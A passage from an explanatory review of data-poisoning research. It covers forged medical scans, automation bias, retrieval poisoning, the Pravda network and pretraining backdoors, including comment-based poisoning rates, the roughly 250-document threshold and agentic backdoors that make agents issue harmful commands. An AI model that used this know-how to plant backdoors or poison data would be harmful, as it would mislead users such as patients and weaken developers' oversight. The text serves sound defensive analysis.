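The radiologists and the software were almost always right on the untouched scans in the first round, so poor reading does not explain the errors. The detailed counts for removals are somewhat lower than the headline figures. The radiologists missed the disease in 81 of 90 readings (90%), and the software still flagged four of the 30 patients. The figures after the warning rest on only 15 readings each, so a few different judgements would have changed them considerably. Mirsky and colleagues also give averages of 70% and 90% after the warning, but these fit the other figures only if the software counts as a fourth reader that every forgery deceived.

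The warning helped with added tumours, which a suspicious reader can examine, but a removed tumour leaves only ordinary-looking tissue. One radiologist learned to recognise a pattern that revealed several of the added tumours. The warning also made the radiologists doubt genuine scans, and they had little confidence in their verdicts. Mirsky and colleagues point out that a doctor who expects to be wrong may not report a suspicion.

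Cruder forgeries are much easier to spot. When the researchers used a program to paste tumours from other patients into ten scans, one radiologist identified all ten but also called three of ten genuine cancers fake. The pasted tumours cut through airways and had the wrong grain. How well experts can detect forgeries therefore depends on the forger's tools, which have improved since 2019.

A later study tested whether radiologists and AI models could recognise X-rays generated entirely by AI. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes tests with 17 radiologists in six countries and 264 images, half of them synthetic. Before the radiologists knew the purpose of the study, 41% of them (seven of the 17, according to the medical news service ReachMD) noticed the fakes. Once they knew, they told real from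 synthetic with 75% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50%. Years of experience made no difference. Four multimodal language models, which can read images as well as text, scored between 57% and 85% on the same pictures. One of them, GPT-4o, had generated the fakes but missed some of them. Recognising an entirely artificial image is a different task from finding one altered spot in a real patient's scan.

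A digital signature can reveal that a scan was altered, however realistic it looks. The scanner uses a secret key to calculate a code from the image, and any later change to the image makes the code invalid. Mirsky and colleagues consider this the best way to detect their attack. The standard file format for medical images already has room for signatures, but they had not seen a hospital use them. In a covert penetration test, they had intercepted and altered scans inside a working hospital's network, which did not encrypt its traffic. The software supplier, with over 2,000 installations, told them that encryption was "not common practice". The radiologists' 2026 study also recommends signing images when they are captured. Like a protected meter, a signed scan is useful because the attacker lacks access, so signing offers no protection if the attacker controls the scanner itself.

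### How often doctors accept wrong advice

In the CT experiment, the radiologists judged the scans themselves. A doctor who uses a decision-support system also sees the machine's recommendation, and developers often count on that doctor to catch its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard contrary evidence, weakens this safeguard.

The largest effect comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced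 ones. This sequence resembles a selective attack, in which users come to trust a system before it fails. But no selective attacker would risk errors in nearly a third of cases, and readers might respond differently to a tool they had used for years.

Experience provided more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only seven when a false AI finding marked the same scans. The very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable in both conditions. Three readers per group are too few to establish how much protection experience gives. The experiment also tested only false alarms, not missed disease.

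Language models can mislead even doctors who have learned about the risk. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. Consulting the recommendations was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Half of the recommendations offered to the lower-scoring group were still sound, so the loss on the affected cases was probably larger than the difference in average scores.

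A second opinion can recover part of this loss. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic-light signal calculated from the judgements of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The three additional models can expose a false recommendation as long as whatever misled the first model has not misled them too.

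### A few documents among millions

A handful of false texts can mislead a system that looks up documents before it answers, even if its document store holds millions of texts, because of the way the software selects documents.

The search component, or retriever, converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. It scores each text by its similarity to the question and passes only the k best matches to the language model. Each score depends only on that text and the question, so adding a million documents about other subjects does not lower a planted text's score. Only a genuine document that matches the question more closely can push the planted text down the ranking.

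Suppose a hospital's store contains two million texts, four of which cover the right warfarin dose for patients with kidney disease, and the system passes the five texts that best match a question to the model. If an attacker plants five texts that match the dosing question more closely than those four, the model receives only planted texts, although they make up 0.00025% of the store. As in the grid, most of the clean data is irrelevant to the point under attack.

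Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever has to select it for the chosen question, and the model has to produce the attacker's answer when given the text. These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question would match it perfectly but contain no answer. In their best-known test, they planted five texts for each chosen question in a store of 2,681,468 texts, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attacker in this test could not read the store or try out questions on the retriever or the model.

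The result also holds with fewer texts. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attacker may plant only one text per question, and the attack still outperformed earlier ones on several sets of questions. If the system passes several documents to the model, the single planted text has to outweigh the others. Giving the model truthful documents therefore does not guarantee a truthful answer, although a system that counted each document as one vote would be harder to mislead.

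These experiments show how a prepared attacker can change the answers to questions chosen in advance. The attacker has to anticipate what users will ask and needs new texts for each question, so changing the answers to a thousand questions takes at least a thousand texts. It is also much harder to plant texts in a store that three pharmacists maintain than in one that draws on the open web. If the system displays its sources, a doctor can open a retrieved page and see who published it, which is not possible with a poisoned pretraining document.

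### What is established about the Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to influence chatbots in this way is the Pravda network. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it consists of about 150 sites that only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. About 40 are in Russian and have addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. Few people seem to read the network's sites. One had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to the technology publication The Decoder.

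Some researchers suspect that the intended audience is software, partly because few people read the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, called the practice "LLM grooming" in February 2025. Its researchers describe corrupting chatbots as the network's "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They infer this from the network's behaviour, but a network of automated sites might also exist to raise search rankings or to satisfy whoever pays for it.

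In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. Some repeated the stories and cited the network's sites. Alarming headlines followed, and other researchers then tried to measure the effect.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found far less. They put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from computers in Manchester and Bern. According to a University of Technology Sydney article on the study (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The article also describes a quick check, which it calls anecdotal, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called two of NewsGuard's stories false and linked to fact-checkers.

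Several things may explain the difference between the studies. NewsGuard took its stories from the network's output, while the later study used a different set of questions and fewer chatbots. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, notes that NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method. The academic researchers described theirs in detail and repeated each question on four computers, because a chatbot may answer differently each time. But they describe their own study as small too, and both teams tested chatbots that developers change often.

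Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they did find to data voids, which are topics on which little credible information exists. A chatbot was more likely to draw on pro-Kremlin sites when few others had covered the subject. The researchers contrast this with manipulation, but the two explanations overlap, because a planted text also has the best chance of being selected when few genuine texts compete with it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes false stories that spread through fringe outlets until AI systems repeat them. The finding about data voids suggests a remedy, since credible coverage of a neglected subject would give the retriever something better to select. It also means that a low average can hide a real risk for a user who asks about an obscure official or a small village near the front.

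None of these studies shows that the network changed what a model learned in training, because the citations could have come from live web searches, which would make them retrieval poisoning. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask the same models the same questions with web search switched off. Hershkovitz states that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", citing Wikipedia's links to the network and chatbots' answers. Of the more than 1,900 links, 922 were in the Russian edition, 580 in the Ukrainian one, and roughly 400 in the other 42 languages. Neither the links nor the answers show whether any of the material reached users through training.

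### One corrupted source for the analyst and the machine

An intelligence analyst who doubts an AI system's answer will usually look for confirmation. Hershkovitz warns that this may fail because people and AI systems increasingly draw on the same material, including Wikipedia, scientific literature and open data sets. For example, an AI assistant might report that a Ukrainian official has fled abroad. The analyst finds the same claim on Wikipedia, which cites a news site. A search turns up five more sites with the story, but all these sources may be copies of one text.

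As with the three meters that all rise by 10, the sources agree because the attacker altered them together, and the analyst's check measures only their agreement. A grid operator can know which meters are protected, but the analyst has to trace each report back to where it first appeared, which is slow when a network of 150 sites republishes other people's work. Asking more AI systems does not help if they search the same web. In the traffic light trial, three models that had all found the same planted page would have turned the light green.

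## How poison gets into very large training sets, and how much is needed

As soon as a planted web page is online, it can mislead a chatbot that searches the web. It can influence training only if a crawler, the program that collects pages for a corpus, saves it, the developer's filters let it through, and enough such pages get in to change what the model learns. Nobody has shown how far the Pravda network's material got through these steps, but experiments with open data sets give some idea of how much planted text fails to get through and how much is needed to affect a model.

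### Expired addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways to poison training data. One exploits data sets that are distributed as lists of web addresses rather than as files. Each developer downloads the content separately, often long after someone compiled the list, and by then some of the domains have expired. An attacker who buys an expired domain can choose what developers download from it.

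The other attack exploits the regular snapshots of Wikipedia that many developers use. Volunteers usually remove false edits, but a snapshot preserves any edit an attacker makes just before it is taken. Carlini's team conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, applied that estimate to the corpus behind OLMo, a family of open language models. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of that corpus, so an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of it through Wikipedia alone.

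Wikipedia matters much less in newer corpora. It accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus for the latest OLMo models, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The older figure measures the amount of data instead of the number of documents, so the two are not strictly comparable. An attacker who wants to reach most of a modern corpus has to get text onto ordinary websites.

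### From a web comment to a training document

One way to do that is to post comments on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. They assumed an attacker who can use the web like anyone else but can't see the developer's data or choose which pages the crawler saves. The probability of inclusion is then a product of three others:

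P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page survives curation)

Each factor after the first applies only to what the earlier stages let through. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real users, they posted nothing on live sites and worked with saved copies of pages instead. They replaced the existing comments with planted texts of about 38 words and ran the copies through publicly available software of the kind that produced Dolma 3.

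| Stage | Share that gets through | Left from 1,000,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three stages make up curation, and only 5.5% of pages survive them. Overall, about 0.13% of attempts succeed, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most of those pages have no comment system, so the attacker would place only about 6,400 comments, which makes the task look easier than the number of pages suggests.

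Only about 23% of the pages with comments accept them from people without an account, so an attacker who kept to these would have to look through more than 800,000 pages to place the same number of comments. The estimate also leaves out spam filters on the websites' servers, moderators who delete comments, and the chance that the crawler never returns to a page after the attacker has posted there. Commercial developers may also filter their data differently. The 0.13% is therefore better read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for one open pipeline.

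The filters removed most of the planted comments, but genuine comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The researchers also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but this did not significantly improve survival. This is probably because the filters assess whole documents, so whether a two-sentence comment survives depends mainly on the article above it. Quality filtering therefore forces an attacker to post more comments, but it hardly selects against poison.

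Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removes some kinds of poison far more often than others. A fluent claim that one company's product is better than a rival's survived in 65.3% of the rephrased documents. Nonsense text survived in 1.2%, and the trigger of a backdoor meant to disable a model's safety training survived in 6.7%. Rephrasing would probably remove an odd trigger phrase from a planted text about warfarin, but it could easily leave a plainly worded false dose in place.

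The same method can also rule out a route. Anyone can buy space from the automated networks that place advertisements on websites, so Graf and colleagues checked whether the text of these advertisements reaches training data. They examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because the network fills a slot only when a visitor's browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most slots now held an advertisement, but usually in a separate frame that kept it out of the page's text. The few slots with readable text contained only automatic suggestions from Google or stray code. Advertising networks separate their content from the page for reasons unrelated to AI, but this also protects the training data. The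 study did not cover sponsored articles, which the site's owner places in the page itself.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Until recently, researchers expressed the amount of poison as a share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues trained models of between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained the models further on clean data to turn them into chatbots. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made models produce gibberish after a trigger, another made them repeat confidential instructions after a trigger, and the third made them favour certain products and false facts without any trigger. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after the further training. The gibberish backdoor persisted even when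 only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

If an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, larger training sets are harder to attack. At 0.1%, an attacker needs a billion poisoned tokens for every trillion in the corpus. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so a rate of 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens. Their experiment could not show whether the share or the absolute amount made the difference.

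Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the two separately. Hershkovitz's figure of 250 documents comes from this study. The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They trained each of the eight combinations of model and corpus three times with each number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72 runs.

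The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size tested, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. For the 600-million-parameter model on its standard corpus, 100 documents made up 0.0014% of the tokens, and the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016%, and the attack worked. The attack therefore failed at a poison rate almost nine times as high as one at which it worked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rate determines whether an attack works. The earlier results also fit a threshold in the absolute number of poisoned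 tokens. Souly and colleagues' threshold lies between 168,000 and 420,000 poisoned tokens, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments a million tokens clearly worked while 100,000 did not.

A simple reason that larger corpora don't dilute the poison is that no clean document contains the trigger, as with the odd phrase in the referral letter. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could in principle have compensated for dilution. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned documents also decided the outcome when the researchers varied the amount of clean text and kept the model size fixed.

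Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two further settings. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever the rate. The only exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same batch (the group of examples that training processes before each adjustment of the parameters), perhaps because it has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the success of a given number of poisoned ones.

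The experiments of Graf and colleagues allow another check, which they did not make themselves. They pretrained models of several sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter and mixed in texts that praised one company over its rival, with no trigger. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Multiplying their poison rates by the size of each corpus gives the approximate number of poisoned tokens.

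| Model size | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the attacker's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poison produced similar shifts even though the rates differed tenfold. At the same rate of 0.01%, the shift was almost twice as large in the bigger model, which was trained on eleven times as much poison. This comparison is weaker evidence than the runs with a fixed model size, because model size and corpus size changed together. It suggests, however, that the absolute amount of poison also matters in attacks that don't use gibberish or triggers.

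### What the 250 documents leave open

Nobody would follow the advice of a decision-support system that produced gibberish. An attacker who wants the system to recommend a plausible but wrong dose for certain patients needs the model to learn something more specific. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and left open whether more complex ones require more data.

The researchers' largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, while developers of commercial models train on trillions. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as corpus size varied about fortyfold, so a sudden change just beyond that range is unlikely, but applying the result to commercial models is still an extrapolation. The minimum may also be below 250 documents, since the researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250.

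Backdoors can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training the German-switching models on clean data alone, for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate slowly declined. Three mixtures of poisoned and clean data had all produced success rates near 100%, but the rates then fell at different speeds, and one that fell faster than another at first ended up higher. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. In the 72 main runs, poison was scattered throughout training, so some always came near the end, leaving the backdoor little time to fade. A real attacker can't count on this if the developer finishes training on a smaller set of carefully chosen texts. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant.

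These limits affect the estimate for web comments, because the figure of 190,000 attempts treats a page with a planted comment as equivalent to one of Souly and colleagues' documents. Each of their documents contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish, but the planted comments were about 38 words long, so 250 comments would contain only about a thirtieth as much text as the 250 documents. No experiment has tested whether that would be enough. Rephrasing also destroys the kind of nonsense that worked in pretraining.

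### Backdoors that survive clean post-training

To affect the finished model, a backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive post-training, which is several further stages of training on data that developers usually select themselves. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor could survive all of these stages and trigger an action rather than text. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. This post-training consisted of fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

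The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command when it read a trigger. The researchers compared a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, with ordinary text that would be on the target's computers anyway.

| Model size | Success with ordinary text as trigger | Success with a rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
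| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The figures are high partly because the researchers gave each prompt to the agent 32 times and recorded a success if it issued the command at least once. They reasoned that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, but the chance on any one occasion is lower than these figures. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the command on some tasks and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on others. They also scored as well as clean models on general tests.

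Right after pretraining, the attack had hardly any effect because the models had not yet learned the format for receiving tasks and issuing commands as an agent. The first stage of clean fine-tuning taught them that format, and the backdoor began to work. Later stages did little to remove it: with the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. A hospital that tested a pretrained model before building a system on it could therefore find nothing wrong and still end up with a poisoned system.

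The poison also worked better when it was less conspicuous. Documents that stated the false rule in ordinary prose were far more effective than those that imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed it. In the largest model, the imitated conversations achieved 3.2% with the ordinary trigger, compared with the 92.7% in the table. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. This makes detection harder, because a paragraph of technical documentation is harder to filter out than a transcript in an unusual place.

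#### Much weaker at low rates

The backdoor worked much less often when there was less poison. With the rare trigger and the largest model, its success rate was 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% in the run the researchers used for comparison, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. They trained only one model at each of the lower rates and attribute the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to chance. The 250 documents that were enough for gibberish are evidently not enough for every backdoor. The lowest rate corresponds to 2,500 documents, ten times as many, and the agent still issued the command for only about 14 of 1,000 prompts, with 32 attempts at each.

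It is impossible to tell whether the count or the rate was responsible, because the corpus always had 100 billion tokens and both fell together. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, but their results with the rare trigger suggest otherwise. A filter that removed 90% of the poison would have reduced the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. The conclusion may still hold for the ordinary trigger, which was much more effective at 0.1%, but they did not test that trigger at lower rates.

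#### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

All the models in these experiments were trained on the same corpus with the same poison, so their size is the most likely reason for the increase from 13.1% to 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain a rare association better through post-training, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, so their expectation about frontier models is a long extrapolation.

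Graf and colleagues observed the opposite trend. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the bias towards the attacker's company was about 19 points in both their smallest and largest models before post-training. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced it to 7.4 points in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 2.6 points in the largest (1.3 billion). The 2.6-point figure comes from only 60 test questions and may well be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues, however, still found such biases after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

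Part of the difference might come from whether the attack uses a trigger. Clean post-training data rarely contains an attacker's trigger, so training on it does little to remove the behavior the trigger sets off, whereas a general preference can shift whenever training changes how the model answers ordinary questions. None of the three teams tested this explanation. They also used different post-training data and different measures of success, so the effect of model size remains unsettled.

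### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In the results so far, adding clean data either weakened the poison or made little difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in fine-tuning in which clean data made the poison effective. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Every request contained the same first name, which served as the trigger. The researchers kept only answers that consisted of numbers, so the resulting 5,000 examples contained no German.

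A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these 5,000 examples, never answered in German. The researchers then added clean examples, which were lists the original model had written without the instruction for requests with other names or no name. As the number of clean examples increased to 100,000, the share of German answers to ordinary questions mentioning the first name rose from 0% to 72%. Questions with other names still received no German answers.

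Longer training does not explain the change, because a model trained on the poisoned examples alone, for as many steps as the largest mixture had required, still gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones produced at most 4% German answers. When the training set was held at 30,000 examples, the effect was absent if all were clean or all were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. A second set of runs with the same mixture reached only 36.7%, so the rise and fall is better established than the height of the peak.

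A list of numbers can pass on a preference for German. Earlier research had established this phenomenon, called subliminal learning, and found that it works only between models with the same origin. Clarke and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without relying on subliminal learning. They trained models on 600 archaic bird names with a trigger and added up to 20,000 current bird names without one. The share of answers on unrelated subjects that were in 19th-century style rose from at most 10% to 71.9%. The language model that judged these answers counted too many as positive. A person who checked 220 of its positive verdicts on another model's answers agreed with only 55.5% of them.

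In an experiment with handwritten digits, the poison worked without additional clean data on the kinds of input the attacker had poisoned, but needed such data to spread to other kinds. The researchers put a white patch on images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The training data also included the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, without the patch and with correct labels. After training on 500 poisoned images, the classifier classified almost every patched digit from 0 to 4 as a 7, with or without additional clean data. Without the additional data, it classified only 9.8% of the other digits as 7 when they carried the patch. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this share to 60.5%.

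#### The regression account

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the first name). Because the two always appear together, training could link the German to either one.

Let t be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task and g the part it attributes to the trigger. On poisoned examples, t + g should equal 1, and on clean examples of the same task, t should equal 0. Training also penalises changes from the original model, and the penalty is much smaller for t because the model represents the task more strongly than a single name. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training minimises

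n_p (1 − t − g)² + q n_c t² + a t² + c g²

Here a and c are the two penalties, with a much smaller than c. The number q expresses how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a simple ratio:

g / t = (a + q n_c) / c

Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. Without clean data, the ratio is 1 to 30, so almost all of the behaviour goes to the task. Ordinary questions do not involve lists of numbers, and the model answers them in English. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, the ratio is about 67 to 1, because any weight on the task would now produce errors on all of them. The behaviour moves to the trigger, which also works in ordinary questions. The full solution for the trigger's part is

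g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity q | Part attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 25% |

The formula reproduces the main observations. Clean data of the same kind strengthens the backdoor, but only up to a limit that depends on the number of poisoned examples. Unrelated data has no effect, and the German answers stayed at 0% when general questions and answers replaced the clean lists. Measurements of the models' internal states also fit the formula. Training on poison alone shifted these states slightly towards German whatever name the question contained, while training on the mixture produced a much larger shift that occurred only with the trigger.

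Contrary to the formula, another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. Too much clean data could also weaken the effect when poison was scarce. With 500 poisoned examples, German answers reached 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean examples, but only 0% and 2% with 200,000. The decline began when the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. This can't be a general limit, because Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 documents, and batches would have needed about a billion tokens to contain an average of one. Clarke and colleagues call their mathematical model a simplified hypothesis. They tested small language models, mostly by fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters, and did not test pretraining.

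The finding changes less for attackers than it seems to, because developers nearly always mix data from several sources and so supply the clean examples themselves, but it matters more to anyone who checks a data set before using it. A hospital might receive 5,000 past cases from a contractor, train a trial model on them alone and find nothing wrong. The same records could produce a backdoor when mixed with 100,000 similar cases of the hospital's own. The hospital would therefore have to train the trial model on the combined data.

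### Count, rate and contrast

How much poison an attacker needs depends on which genuine records affect the same decision. If a trigger never occurs in genuine data, no genuine records counteract it, so success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training set, as it did when models were poisoned to produce gibberish or switch languages. The number needed varies with the behaviour. A few hundred documents were enough to produce gibberish, while 2,500 had almost no effect on an agent's commands.

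Genuine records do dilute false advice about existing cases. In the invented hospital, the forged records' share of the subgroup determined the dose. If the hospital collected another 400 genuine records from that subgroup, the attacker would need another 100 forged ones for the same effect, but a million records of other patients would make no difference. Attacks meant to worsen a model's general performance depend on the poisoned share of the whole training set, as do some backdoors. Clarke and colleagues note that one backdoor in preference data failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

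| Aim of the attack | What mainly decides success | Effect of more clean data |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour after a trigger that genuine data lacks | Poison count | Little, though later clean training can weaken it |
| Wrong advice on cases that genuine data covers | Poison rate among records of such cases | Weaker if it covers the same cases, otherwise little change |
| Worse performance in general | Poison rate in the whole data set | Weaker |
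| Spreading a behaviour to new inputs through a trigger | Poison count and contrast with clean data | Stronger if it shows the same task without the trigger |

These categories can overlap. The praise for one company had no trigger and concerned subjects that ordinary web pages also cover, yet before post-training its effect followed the number of poisoned documents more closely than their share of the training data. This may be because few web pages compare the two companies directly, so even a large corpus contained little text to counteract the praise. Genuine text about a rare drug interaction may be just as scarce.

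Souly and colleagues point out that when an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, a larger corpus helps the attacker because it offers more places to plant the same number of documents.

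## The arithmetic of looking for poison in a very large data set

A larger corpus also makes the planted documents harder to find. The largest corpus that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 260 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents were enough. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per document, it held 260 million documents, of which about one in a million was poisoned. The calculations below use this corpus, but they are illustrations, not results of the experiment.

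### Most alarms are false

Suppose a detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 248 of the 250 poisoned documents, but also 2.6 million clean ones. Only about one flag in 10,500 is correct, a precision of roughly 0.01%. The hospital's detector had the same false-positive rate and a recall of only 75%, yet its precision was 13% because one in 500 of the hospital's cases was poisoned.

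With π for the poison rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Half of the flags are correct when the two terms in the denominator are equal. In this corpus, that requires a false-positive rate of about one in a million.

| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Precision at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,600,000 | 0.01% |
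| 1 in 10,000 | 26,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,600 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 260 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 26 | 90% |

Raising recall from 50% to 99% can at most double precision, while lowering the false-positive rate can increase it several thousandfold.

Axelsson made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are genuine. Axelsson found no experiments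 on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but research on control rooms in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time.

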